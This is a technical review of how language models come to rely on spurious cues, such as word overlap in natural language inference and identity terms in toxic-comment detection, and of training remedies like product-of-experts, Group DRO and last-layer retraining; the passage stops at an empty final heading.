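# Reducing language models' reliance on spurious cues through prompting and training

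## What spurious cues are and how reliance on them is measured

A spurious cue is a feature of an input that correlates with the right answer in some body of data but does not determine it. Language models pick up such cues readily. A model that sorts online comments into toxic and harmless ones may react to the mere mention of a religious group, and a model that answers questions may agree with whatever guess the user includes in the prompt. The model looks competent as long as the cue and the right answer occur together, so its reliance on the cue shows only when they don't. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model learns to predict from spurious cues because doing so lowers its training error. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the other names for this problem and its close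 relatives.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Paid crowd workers write many of the hypotheses. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that these workers tend to make entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, so entailed hypotheses share unusually many words with their premises.

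Suppose, then, a training set of 1,000 sentence pairs with two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". In 500 pairs the word overlap is high, meaning that nearly every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and 450 of these are entailments. In the other 500 the overlap is low, and 450 of these are not entailments. Half of all the pairs are entailments, but

P(entailment | high overlap) = 450/500 = 0.9.

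Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a data artifact by this kind of inequality, in which the probability of the label given the cue differs from the overall probability of the label. The inequality describes a single dataset, and calling the cue spurious also requires looking at the data on which the model will be tested or used. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that machine-learning papers typically use the word for correlations that fail at test time. The meaning of the two sentences determines the label in both datasets, but if only half of the high-overlap pairs in the new data are entailments, P(entailment | high overlap) drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and overlap no longer helps predict the label.

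*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the target beyond the core during training but not in deployment. This definition fits natural language inference badly. The meaning of the sentences completely determines the label, so overlap between them adds no information even in the training set. The definition would therefore not count overlap as spurious, even though models use it.

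### Why standard training learns the cue

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model f that minimises the average error over all n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Nothing in the formula separates a right answer reached through meaning from a right answer reached through overlap. And overlap is cheap. Take the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A model that answers 50–50 every time has an average loss of 0.693. A model that looks only at overlap, and gives the likelier label a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of 0.325. More than half of the loss has gone before the model has learned anything about meaning.

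The early success also weakens the signal for learning anything else. Under this loss, how strongly an example changes the model's output during training is proportional to one minus the probability of the right label. For the 900 pairs that fit the rule, that difference has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves this effect for a simplified network. Once the network has learned one feature quickly, the examples containing it contribute little gradient, and the network may not learn other predictive features.

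The 100 exceptions still strongly affect training, but whether they make the model learn meaning depends on whether it can memorise them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) showed this on a synthetic task with almost the same numbers. The cue matched the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples, and was scaled up so that the model would learn it sooner than the true feature. When the inputs contained only the cue and the true feature, the model learned the cue first, then used the true feature to fix the exceptions, and generalised well. When each input also contained its own random noise, the model memorised the exceptions by their noise, reached zero training loss and never came to rely on the true feature. Real sentences are full of incidental detail, so the case with noise is probably the relevant one.

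A model's reliance on a feature depends on how easily the model can detect it, as well as on how often the feature is right. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties availability and predictivity. In their synthetic data, a core feature was right 90% of the time and a rival feature 85% of the time, but the rival's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the rival more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A feature's frequency in the data can have a similar effect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks in which the error along a feature shrinks with training time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is larger for features that most of the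 data share. The networks learn these features first, and the features also keep more influence after training.

Models can rely on a spurious cue even when the true feature is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained classifiers to sort handwritten digits into two classes, with a two-valued "background colour" as the cue. The digit features alone separated the classes perfectly, yet accuracy on data with the colours reversed fell steadily as the colour became a better predictor in training. These networks are small and were trained mostly on images or artificial data, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

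Fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The first round of training, called pre-training, has already made some features easy to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work in which a feature's influence was predicted by how extractable it was after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data offered for it. Rebalancing changes that evidence by resampling or reweighting the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In the example, cutting each group of 450 pairs down to 50 would do this, but it would discard 800 pairs. Consistency training instead trains a model to respond the same way with and without a cue in the prompt.

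Prompting does not change the model's weights. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the new question. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out reasoning steps before its answer.

### The same cue as legitimate evidence

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, so "pizza" is a spurious cue for sentiment. But if the task is to identify what the review is about, "pizza" gives the answer and "amazing" is irrelevant. Correlations alone cannot show which word is spurious for a given task. Eisenstein concludes, it seems rightly, that this requires knowledge of what makes the label true.

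Word overlap is a more awkward case than pizza. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish a feature's necessity (how likely the label is to change if one alters the feature) from its sufficiency (how likely the label is to appear if one adds the feature). A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while negation words and word overlap score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and removes the entailment, so a model that ignored shared words would be bad at inference.

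The aim for cues of this kind is selectivity, which means resisting the cue when it is wrong and still using it when it is right. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a paper on automatic marking of learners' speech, gives a usable test for overuse, in which a shortcut is present when the model's predictions correlate with the feature more strongly than the human labels do. In the 1,000 pairs, overlap has a correlation of 0.8 with the labels and 1 with the predictions of the rule "overlap means entailment", so the rule counts as a shortcut.

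### From a correlation in the data to a cue in use

A model trained on the 1,000 pairs could exploit overlap, but that does not show that it does. For some years researchers treated the two claims as nearly the same. A popular check was to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that such a classifier reached 70% on SNLI, an early large inference dataset, against 91% for a model that saw both sentences. The hypotheses therefore contain strong cues. To test whether the full model depended on them, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a simple baseline had got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. The full model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten SNLI examples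 right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when neutral pairs became entailments. The title's "they don't" is slightly too strong, but the results support the general point that strong cues in a dataset do not prove that a model relies on them.

Ravuru and Srivastava found ten cues in MultiNLI, an inference dataset that draws on several genres of text. The older language model BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten.

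Models can also rely on spurious cues without fine-tuning. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one half of an input, such as the premise, with the same half of a random other example. The model should then change its answer, and they counted how often it did. With more solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer less often, while its accuracy on the ordinary test data went up.

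### Four measures

An in-distribution test comes from the same source as the training data, so the cue still predicts the label in it. On a test with the same proportions as the 1,000 pairs, the overlap rule scores 90%. A model that reads for meaning but gets one pair in ten wrong, for reasons unrelated to overlap, would get the same score. The measures below distinguish such a model from the overlap rule. The challenge set in the table consists of high-overlap pairs, half of which are entailments.

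| Measure | Overlap rule | Meaning-based model |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Challenge-set accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Gap between the two | 40 points | 0 points |
| Challenge set: entailments / non-entailments | 100% / 0% | 90% / 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Answers that change when only the overlap changes | 100% | 0% |

The **in-distribution to out-of-distribution gap** is the accuracy a model loses between a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data and one with a different source or construction, where the cue may no longer predict the label. Du and colleagues put this loss at more than 20% for BERT on language-understanding tasks. Some of the loss may come from other causes, since the new test may be harder or cover different subjects. A model can also depend entirely on the cue and show no gap if the new dataset happens to contain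 the same cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that, in image experiments with enough label noise in the training data, models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse out of distribution. A method for reducing reliance on the cue can narrow the gap just by making the model worse on the original test, so both scores should be reported together.

**Challenge-set accuracy by label.** A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test built so that relying on one named cue gives the wrong answer on a known share of items. The overlap rule scores 50% overall, which looks like guessing, but it scores 100% on entailments and 0% on non-entailments. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce the same two figures without using overlap, so low-overlap pairs are needed to rule that out. Hand-built items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue. In tests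 by Joshi and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on non-entailments from HANS, a challenge set for word overlap, but 93.6% on high-overlap non-entailments from MultiNLI's own development data. The HANS sentences require understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably", which MultiNLI seldom tests, so part of the failure may have little to do with overlap.

**Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest accuracy over all groups formed by combining label and cue. The example has four groups, of 450, 50, 50 and 450 pairs, and the overlap rule scores zero on the two small ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups, by its three labels and by whether negation words were present. BERT averaged 82.5% on the test data but 65.7% on its worst group. It scored at least 99.9% on every group in the training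 data, which is consistent with having memorised the exceptions. The measure can't detect reliance on a cue that nobody has labelled. It is also noisy in small groups, where it matters most, because one answer in a group of 50 pairs changes the score by two points.

**Change within counterfactual pairs.** A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the cue. For example, one might replace words in a hypothesis with synonyms, which lowers its overlap with the premise but keeps its meaning, and check whether the answer changes. A model follows the cue if it gives the answer the cue points to and would not have given it without the cue. Of the four measures, this is the most direct evidence that a model uses a cue, since it compares the model with itself on the same item. But a model that gives the same answer to every input would also pass. *Causal Inference in Natural Language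 Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests, where the answer should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should change it.

Counting changed answers also misses partial reliance, because a model can still answer "entailment" after the probability of that answer falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Ravuru and Srivastava measure the shift in probability instead, and their work shows how hard it is to remove a cue without changing anything else. A language model wrote their edits and a different one checked them, yet in an audit of 100 accepted edits, six did not preserve the correct label. An edit that removes one cue can also alter other properties of the sentence. When an edit removes several cues at once, the shift is only an upper bound on what any one of them contributed.

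## Word overlap in sentence-pair inference

MultiNLI, the dataset on which most of this research trains its models, contains 392,702 training pairs. Both word overlap and negation predict the labels. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) measured overlap as the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in both. Overlap averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for all other pairs. They also found at least one of the words "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" and "any" in the hypotheses of 31.5% of contradictions but only 10.4% of other pairs, probably because negating the premise is a quick way to write a contradiction.

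Overlap predicts entailment much better than those averages suggest when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 such pairs that support the rule "overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time, about as often as in the 1,000-pair example. A model can also handle 133 of the 261 exceptions without giving up the rule. In these pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the model can use a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction. That leaves only 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, that contradict the overlap rule and can't be handled by the second shortcut.

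### Testing the hypothesis alone

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the hypothesis-only check on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model. The model scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where chance is 33.3%. Negation accounts for some of the hypothesis-only accuracy above chance, since the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in contradictions and never with another label. Vague wording such as "is outside" points to entailment, because workers often wrote true hypotheses by replacing specific words with general ones.

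Román Jaimes argues that models should be judged against a baseline of 61.6% rather than 33.3%. That is sensible as a warning about the dataset, but given Srikanth and Rudinger's results, it is not a sound way to judge models that see both sentences. The test also can't detect word overlap, because its classifier sees only one of the two sentences.

### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had learned the overlap rule. It targets three versions of the rule. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. The subsequence heuristic requires the words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires them to form a complete grammatical unit of it, such as a clause.

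HANS has 30,000 items, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Half are entailments, so the overlap rule again scores 50%. For each heuristic, the table gives an item it gets wrong, along with the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | Premise and hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT on entailments | BERT on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
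| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. These results are from 2019, for a model with 110 million parameters, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do, but most of the remedies below started from them.

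HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with the 92% that earlier research had reported for MultiNLI. But they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their errors do not seem to come from an overlap rule. BERT's errors do suggest such a rule. It got 0% right when the hypothesis merely swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the model's capacity. BERT probably had the grammatical information, but training on MultiNLI did little to encourage its use.

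### Product of experts

One way to train on MultiNLI as it stands is to give the cue to a second, throwaway model, so that the main model gains little from learning it. This is the idea behind product-of-experts training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do it in two stages, which break down into four steps:

1. Train a cue-only model. For HANS this was a linear classifier with five features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Its probabilities for the labels are b.
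2. For each training pair, add the logarithms of b to those of the main model's probabilities p, and rescale so that the results sum to one: p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).
3. Compute the loss from p̂, but update only the main model.
4. At test time, discard the cue-only model and predict from p.

Take a high-overlap pair from the 1,000-pair example, where 90% of such pairs are entailments. The cue-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9. The main model knows nothing yet and gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

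(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The gradient on the main model's score for the right label is again one minus that label's probability, but the probability is now the combined one. For an entailment pair, the gradient is 0.1, compared with 0.5 in standard training. For an exception, the combined probability of the right label is only 0.1, so the gradient is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The effects over all 500 high-overlap pairs add up as follows.

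| Push on the score for "entailment" | Standard training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, from 450 entailments | 450 × 0.5 = 225 | 450 × 0.1 = 45 |
| Downward, from 50 non-entailments | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 50 × 0.9 = 45 |
| Net upward push | 200 | 0 |

At the start, therefore, training does not push the main model to learn that overlap means entailment. The model can still lower the loss by learning to use meaning, which separates the 450 pairs from the 50. The exact balance depends on accurate probabilities from the cue-only model. If that model were certain and right about a pair, the gradient for that pair would be zero and the main model would learn nothing from it.

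Clark and colleagues used this method to raise BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at once and got a similar gain on HANS, from 61.9% to 66.3%, with a smaller loss on MultiNLI, from 84.5% to 84.2%. Both baseline HANS scores are well above the original BERT result, which averages about 55%. HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, so gains of a few points need several runs to be convincing. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged their results over four runs.

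A simpler method, reweighting, did slightly better on HANS. Clark and colleagues weighted each training pair by one minus the cue-only model's probability for the right label, and BERT reached 69.2%. But reweighting needs pairs on which the cue clearly fails. In one of their artificial datasets, the cue ruled out only one of three labels. The cue-only model therefore gave the right label a probability of about 50% on nearly every pair, so the weights were almost uniform. For that dataset, reweighting raised accuracy on data with a randomised cue by 2 points, while the product raised it by 9.

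Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried debiased focal loss, a steeper weighting that squares that weight by default. In the 1,000-pair example, a pair that fits the rule would get a weight of 0.01 and an exception would get 0.81. The 50 exceptions would then outweigh the 450 pairs that fit, pushing the model away from entailment whenever overlap is high. This method reached 69.3% on HANS, but some of that gain could come from a general shift towards "non-entailment", so the overall score is not enough to judge the method.

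The product can also overcorrect. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. On the marked items, the main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model's contribution. When they removed the cue-only model for testing, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the cue indicated, where an unbiased model would assign 33%. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue on each item fixed this in the artificial data, but on HANS the same change reduced BERT's score to 64.0%.

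These methods do not necessarily erase the cue from the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) covers both the product and the focal loss, and its title states its conclusion.

### Changing the training data

Dataset builders can filter out some of the overlap cue before training, though this may not remove much. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports that a rule based on overlap alone had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 57.0% before filtering. After filtering, it scored 54.1% on the normal set and 39.7% on the hard set.

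A more direct approach is to add the missing exceptions to an existing dataset. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, and BERT then got nearly every HANS item right. BERT could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the test with some sentence types left out of the additions. Its accuracy on non-entailments such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" followed by "The artists saw the authors" rose from 8% to 84%, although it had not trained on that type. On passive sentences that do entail their hypothesis, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The additions still contained passives that did not entail their hypothesis, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

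Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for exceptions to the cue that MultiNLI already contains, without specifying what the cue was. They trained a weak model for five passes through the data and recorded which training examples it got right after each pass. An example is forgettable if the model got it right and later got it wrong, or never got it right. Their weakest model, which ignores word order, had 63,390 forgettable examples. Among these, average word overlap is lower for entailments (0.26) than for other pairs (0.30), the reverse of the usual pattern. A weak model is useful because it has less capacity to memorise the exceptions, which would keep them from being identified as forgettable.

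They fine-tuned BERT on all of MultiNLI and then again, at a lower learning rate, on only the forgettable examples. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The choice of examples matters, since a second round on 63,390 random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%. The first round matters too, since BERT trained on the forgettable examples alone reached only 68.2% on MultiNLI and 55.4% on HANS.

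Part of the gain seems to come from a change in BERT's confidence. Even before the second round of training, BERT tended to give HANS entailments a higher probability of entailment than non-entailments, but word overlap pushed both probabilities so high that a cut-off of 0.5 did not separate them. After the second round, 0.5 was the best cut-off.

**Synthetic counterfactual pairs.** Román Jaimes made new exceptions with a language model. The first step is to find two-word phrases that predict a label, by scoring each phrase w and label l as

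log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

The phrase "Nobody is" scores 8.3 for contradiction. "In the" occurs in far more contradictions but scores only about 2.4, because its presence barely changes the odds of that label. For a sample of pairs containing the top-scoring phrases, a language model then edits the premise as little as possible to change the label, without changing the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside". Adding "inside" to the premise turns the entailment into a contradiction. Two other model calls must both approve each rewrite. Each phrase then appears equally often with two conflicting labels, so it no longer predicts which one is correct.

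Fine-tuning on these pairs alone damaged performance on ordinary data. Dynamic balanced sampling mixes them with an equal number of original SNLI examples, randomly redrawn for every pass. The main measure was consistency, the share of counterfactual pairs for which the model gets both versions right.

| Training of ELECTRA-Small | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.4% | 63.5% |
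| Further training on synthetic and matched original pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, with dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in original data clearly prevents most of the damage. It is unclear whether drawing a fresh sample for every pass helps, because Román Jaimes did not compare it with using a fixed sample. The 468 test pairs also came from the same rewriting process as the training pairs and targeted many of the same phrases, so the 81.0% may not carry over to exceptions that people write. The method was designed for cues in the hypothesis. To produce an entailment, the instructions require a premise that explicitly confirms the hypothesis's details, which could well increase word overlap, and the model was not tested on HANS.

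### Knowing which cue to remove

Product-of-experts training reduces a model's reliance on the cue that the cue-only model captures, but not reliably on other cues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with different cue-only models, then tested it on HANS and on a "hard" set of MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. With a cue-only model that saw just the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.2% on the hard set but fell from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS. With one that used overlap and grammatical structure, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on HANS but by only 0.4 on the hard set. Using both cue-only models together raised accuracy to 78.6% on the hard set and 68.0% on HANS.

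The HANS gains somewhat overstate how well these methods would work in practice, because both research groups chose features for their cue-only models that closely follow the heuristics HANS was built around. A developer would have to guess the cue before seeing the test that reveals it.

Using forgettable examples requires less prior knowledge, but choosing the weak model still means guessing at the cue. The examples from the model that ignores word order did not help on the hard set or on two other collections of difficult inference items. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took forgettable examples from a hypothesis-only model instead, accuracy on the hard set rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. Automatic searches for cues, such as the one with which Ravuru and Srivastava compared several remedies on HANS, may reduce the guesswork.

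### Larger models and the exceptions they need

Using a larger model with more pre-training can improve accuracy on HANS more than any of these remedies did for BERT. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI in the standard way. BERT scored 49.9% on HANS with random starting weights and 62.5% with pre-training. The larger version of BERT scored 71.4%, and the large version of RoBERTa, pre-trained on ten times as much text as BERT, scored 77.1%. The large RoBERTa also had the highest accuracy on MultiNLI, 89.1%, so there was no trade-off between the two tests.

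Pre-training made these models better at learning from a few training examples that break the overlap pattern, but it did not teach them to ignore overlap. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailments in MultiNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise (they counted differently from McCoy and colleagues). They then removed non-entailments from the training set, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did little harm.

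The kind of exception matters too. About 85% of the 727 exceptions illustrate failures of the lexical overlap heuristic, and the smaller RoBERTa scored 88.5% on that part of HANS but only 63.9% on the subsequence part. Learning from rare examples also takes time. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth, so a developer who stops training when the in-distribution score stops improving will stop too early.

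Larger models can also benefit from the remedies. The large version of XLNet, another pre-trained model, scored 76.1% on HANS, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raised this to 83.1% with a second round of training on forgettable examples.

Much larger models still rely on word overlap when fine-tuning data is scarce. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each more than 60 times the size of the original BERT, on a small subset of MultiNLI. If the subset resembled the full dataset, only about two in every thousand pairs were exceptions of the kind Tu and colleagues counted. The models scored 92.0% and 92.8% on MultiNLI and over 99% on HANS entailments, but 39.2% and 45.1% on HANS non-entailments. The same models might do better on HANS if prompted without fine-tuning.

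Gao and colleagues then put a description of the shortcut into the training objective. They added terms to the usual loss that reward the model for predicting the right label after a correct statement of the task's principle and penalise it for predicting that label after a misleading one. Accuracy on the non-entailments rose to 47.5% and 50.3%, so both models still got about half of these items wrong. MultiNLI accuracy changed by no more than half a point.

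## Identity terms in toxic-comment detection

Online forums use classifiers to find toxic comments, and these classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups of people. The spurious cue is the presence of a word such as "Black" or "Muslim", which is a simpler cue than word overlap. The standard dataset, CivilComments-WILDS, contains comments that people really posted. It is one of ten datasets that *WILDS* (2020) brings together to test models under realistic changes in the data.

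The dataset contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowd workers also marked which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Both kinds of label were decided by majority vote. The identity labels don't describe the comment's author. The training set has 269,038 comments and the test set 133,782.

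Each of the eight identities gives two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments, so worst-group accuracy covers 16 groups. Unlike the four groups in the 1,000-pair example, these groups overlap and don't include every comment, because a comment can mention several identities or none.

### How an average of 92% hides a group at 56%

With standard training, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, averaged 92.2% accuracy on the test set but 56.0% on its worst group. Its weakest groups consist of toxic comments, which are much rarer than non-toxic ones. For example, 12,101 test comments that mention Christians are non-toxic and 1,260 are toxic, so a classifier that labeled them all non-toxic would be 90.6% accurate. Because the 1,260 toxic comments make up less than 1% of the test set, missing 44% of them lowers average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

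The low score therefore partly reflects the model's excessive reluctance to call any comment toxic, though the model may also use identity terms as a cue. *WILDS* tested a remedy for the reluctance alone by training the model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using the identity labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%. About 69% is thus a fairer baseline than 56% for any method intended to reduce reliance on identity terms.

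The identity cue is clearer in what remains. The table gives the accuracy of a similar model trained to balance its losses on the two labels. The toxic shares come from the group sizes in the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
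| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The model flags harmless comments about a group more often when a larger share of the comments about that group are toxic. A model that treated the identity term as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern. A model that ignored the term might also produce it, if harmless comments about race resemble toxic ones in other ways or if crowd workers disagree about them more often. *WILDS* raises the second possibility but could not rule it out, because the groups are too small for the usual check, which is to train a model on one group alone.

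### Four ways to balance the groups

**Subsampling** keeps n_min random examples from every group, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. In the example, this leaves 200 of the 1,000 pairs. The method needs a group label for every training example, and it discards most of CivilComments. The smallest group there, toxic comments about other religions, has roughly 1,050 training examples if the training set has the same proportions as the test set. Sixteen groups of that size hold at most 16,800 comments, about 6% of the training data.

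**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps all the data and changes the objective. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over f of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n_g is the size of group g. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. In the 1,000-pair example, the model that looks only at overlap has a loss of 0.105 on the two large groups and 2.303 on the two small ones. On average it beats a model that always answers 50–50, whose loss is 0.693 on every group. Under Group DRO, however, its score is 2.303, so the 50–50 model wins and learning the cue no longer pays.

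But a large network can memorise the small groups, which leaves the Group DRO objective with no training error to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO fails for this reason unless training stops early or strongly penalises large weights. With these restrictions, it improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on an inference task and two image tasks. Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that it can still overfit small groups.

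On CivilComments, identity labels gave Group DRO little advantage. With four groups, based on toxicity and whether a comment mentions Black people, its worst-group accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 69.2% for balancing the toxicity labels alone. The difference is well within the variation between training runs. Using 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, gave similar results.

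**Just Train Twice** guesses which examples need more weight. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model in the standard way, with regularisation, and collects the set E of training examples that it gets wrong. A second model then minimises

Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with λ > 1.

If the first model has learned the overlap rule, E consists of the 100 exceptions. Setting λ to 9 gives them the same total weight as the 900 pairs that fit the rule. The method resembles training on forgettable examples and also fails if the first model memorises the exceptions.

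**Deep Feature Reweighting**, or DFR, starts from the observation that standard training often teaches a network the true feature along with the cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows this for images, where networks learn features of both the object and its background. The fault then lies largely in how the last layer weighs the features, which suggests a cheap repair:

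1. Train the whole network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that each input x has a fixed representation φ(x).
3. Take a small dataset D̂ in which all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer on it by minimising Σ_{i in D̂} ℓ(Wφ(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ), where W and b are the layer's weights and offsets.

In the 1,000-pair example, all 1,000 pairs would shape the representation and only the last layer would depend on the balanced 200. Nguyen's method splits the training data so that it retrains layers on examples that were not used to train the feature extractor.

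The four methods differ in how many group labels they need. The scores below come from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose comparison does not include subsampling.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | CivilComments worst group | CivilComments average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | None | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Subsampling | All | To choose settings | – | – |
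| Group DRO | All | To choose settings | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings, if available | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| DFR | None | To retrain the last layer | 70.1% | 87.2% |

All three methods with scores are close to the 69.2% that *WILDS* got by balancing the labels. Group labels have helped very little on this dataset, though they may still be valuable for other cues.

### Finding the cues automatically

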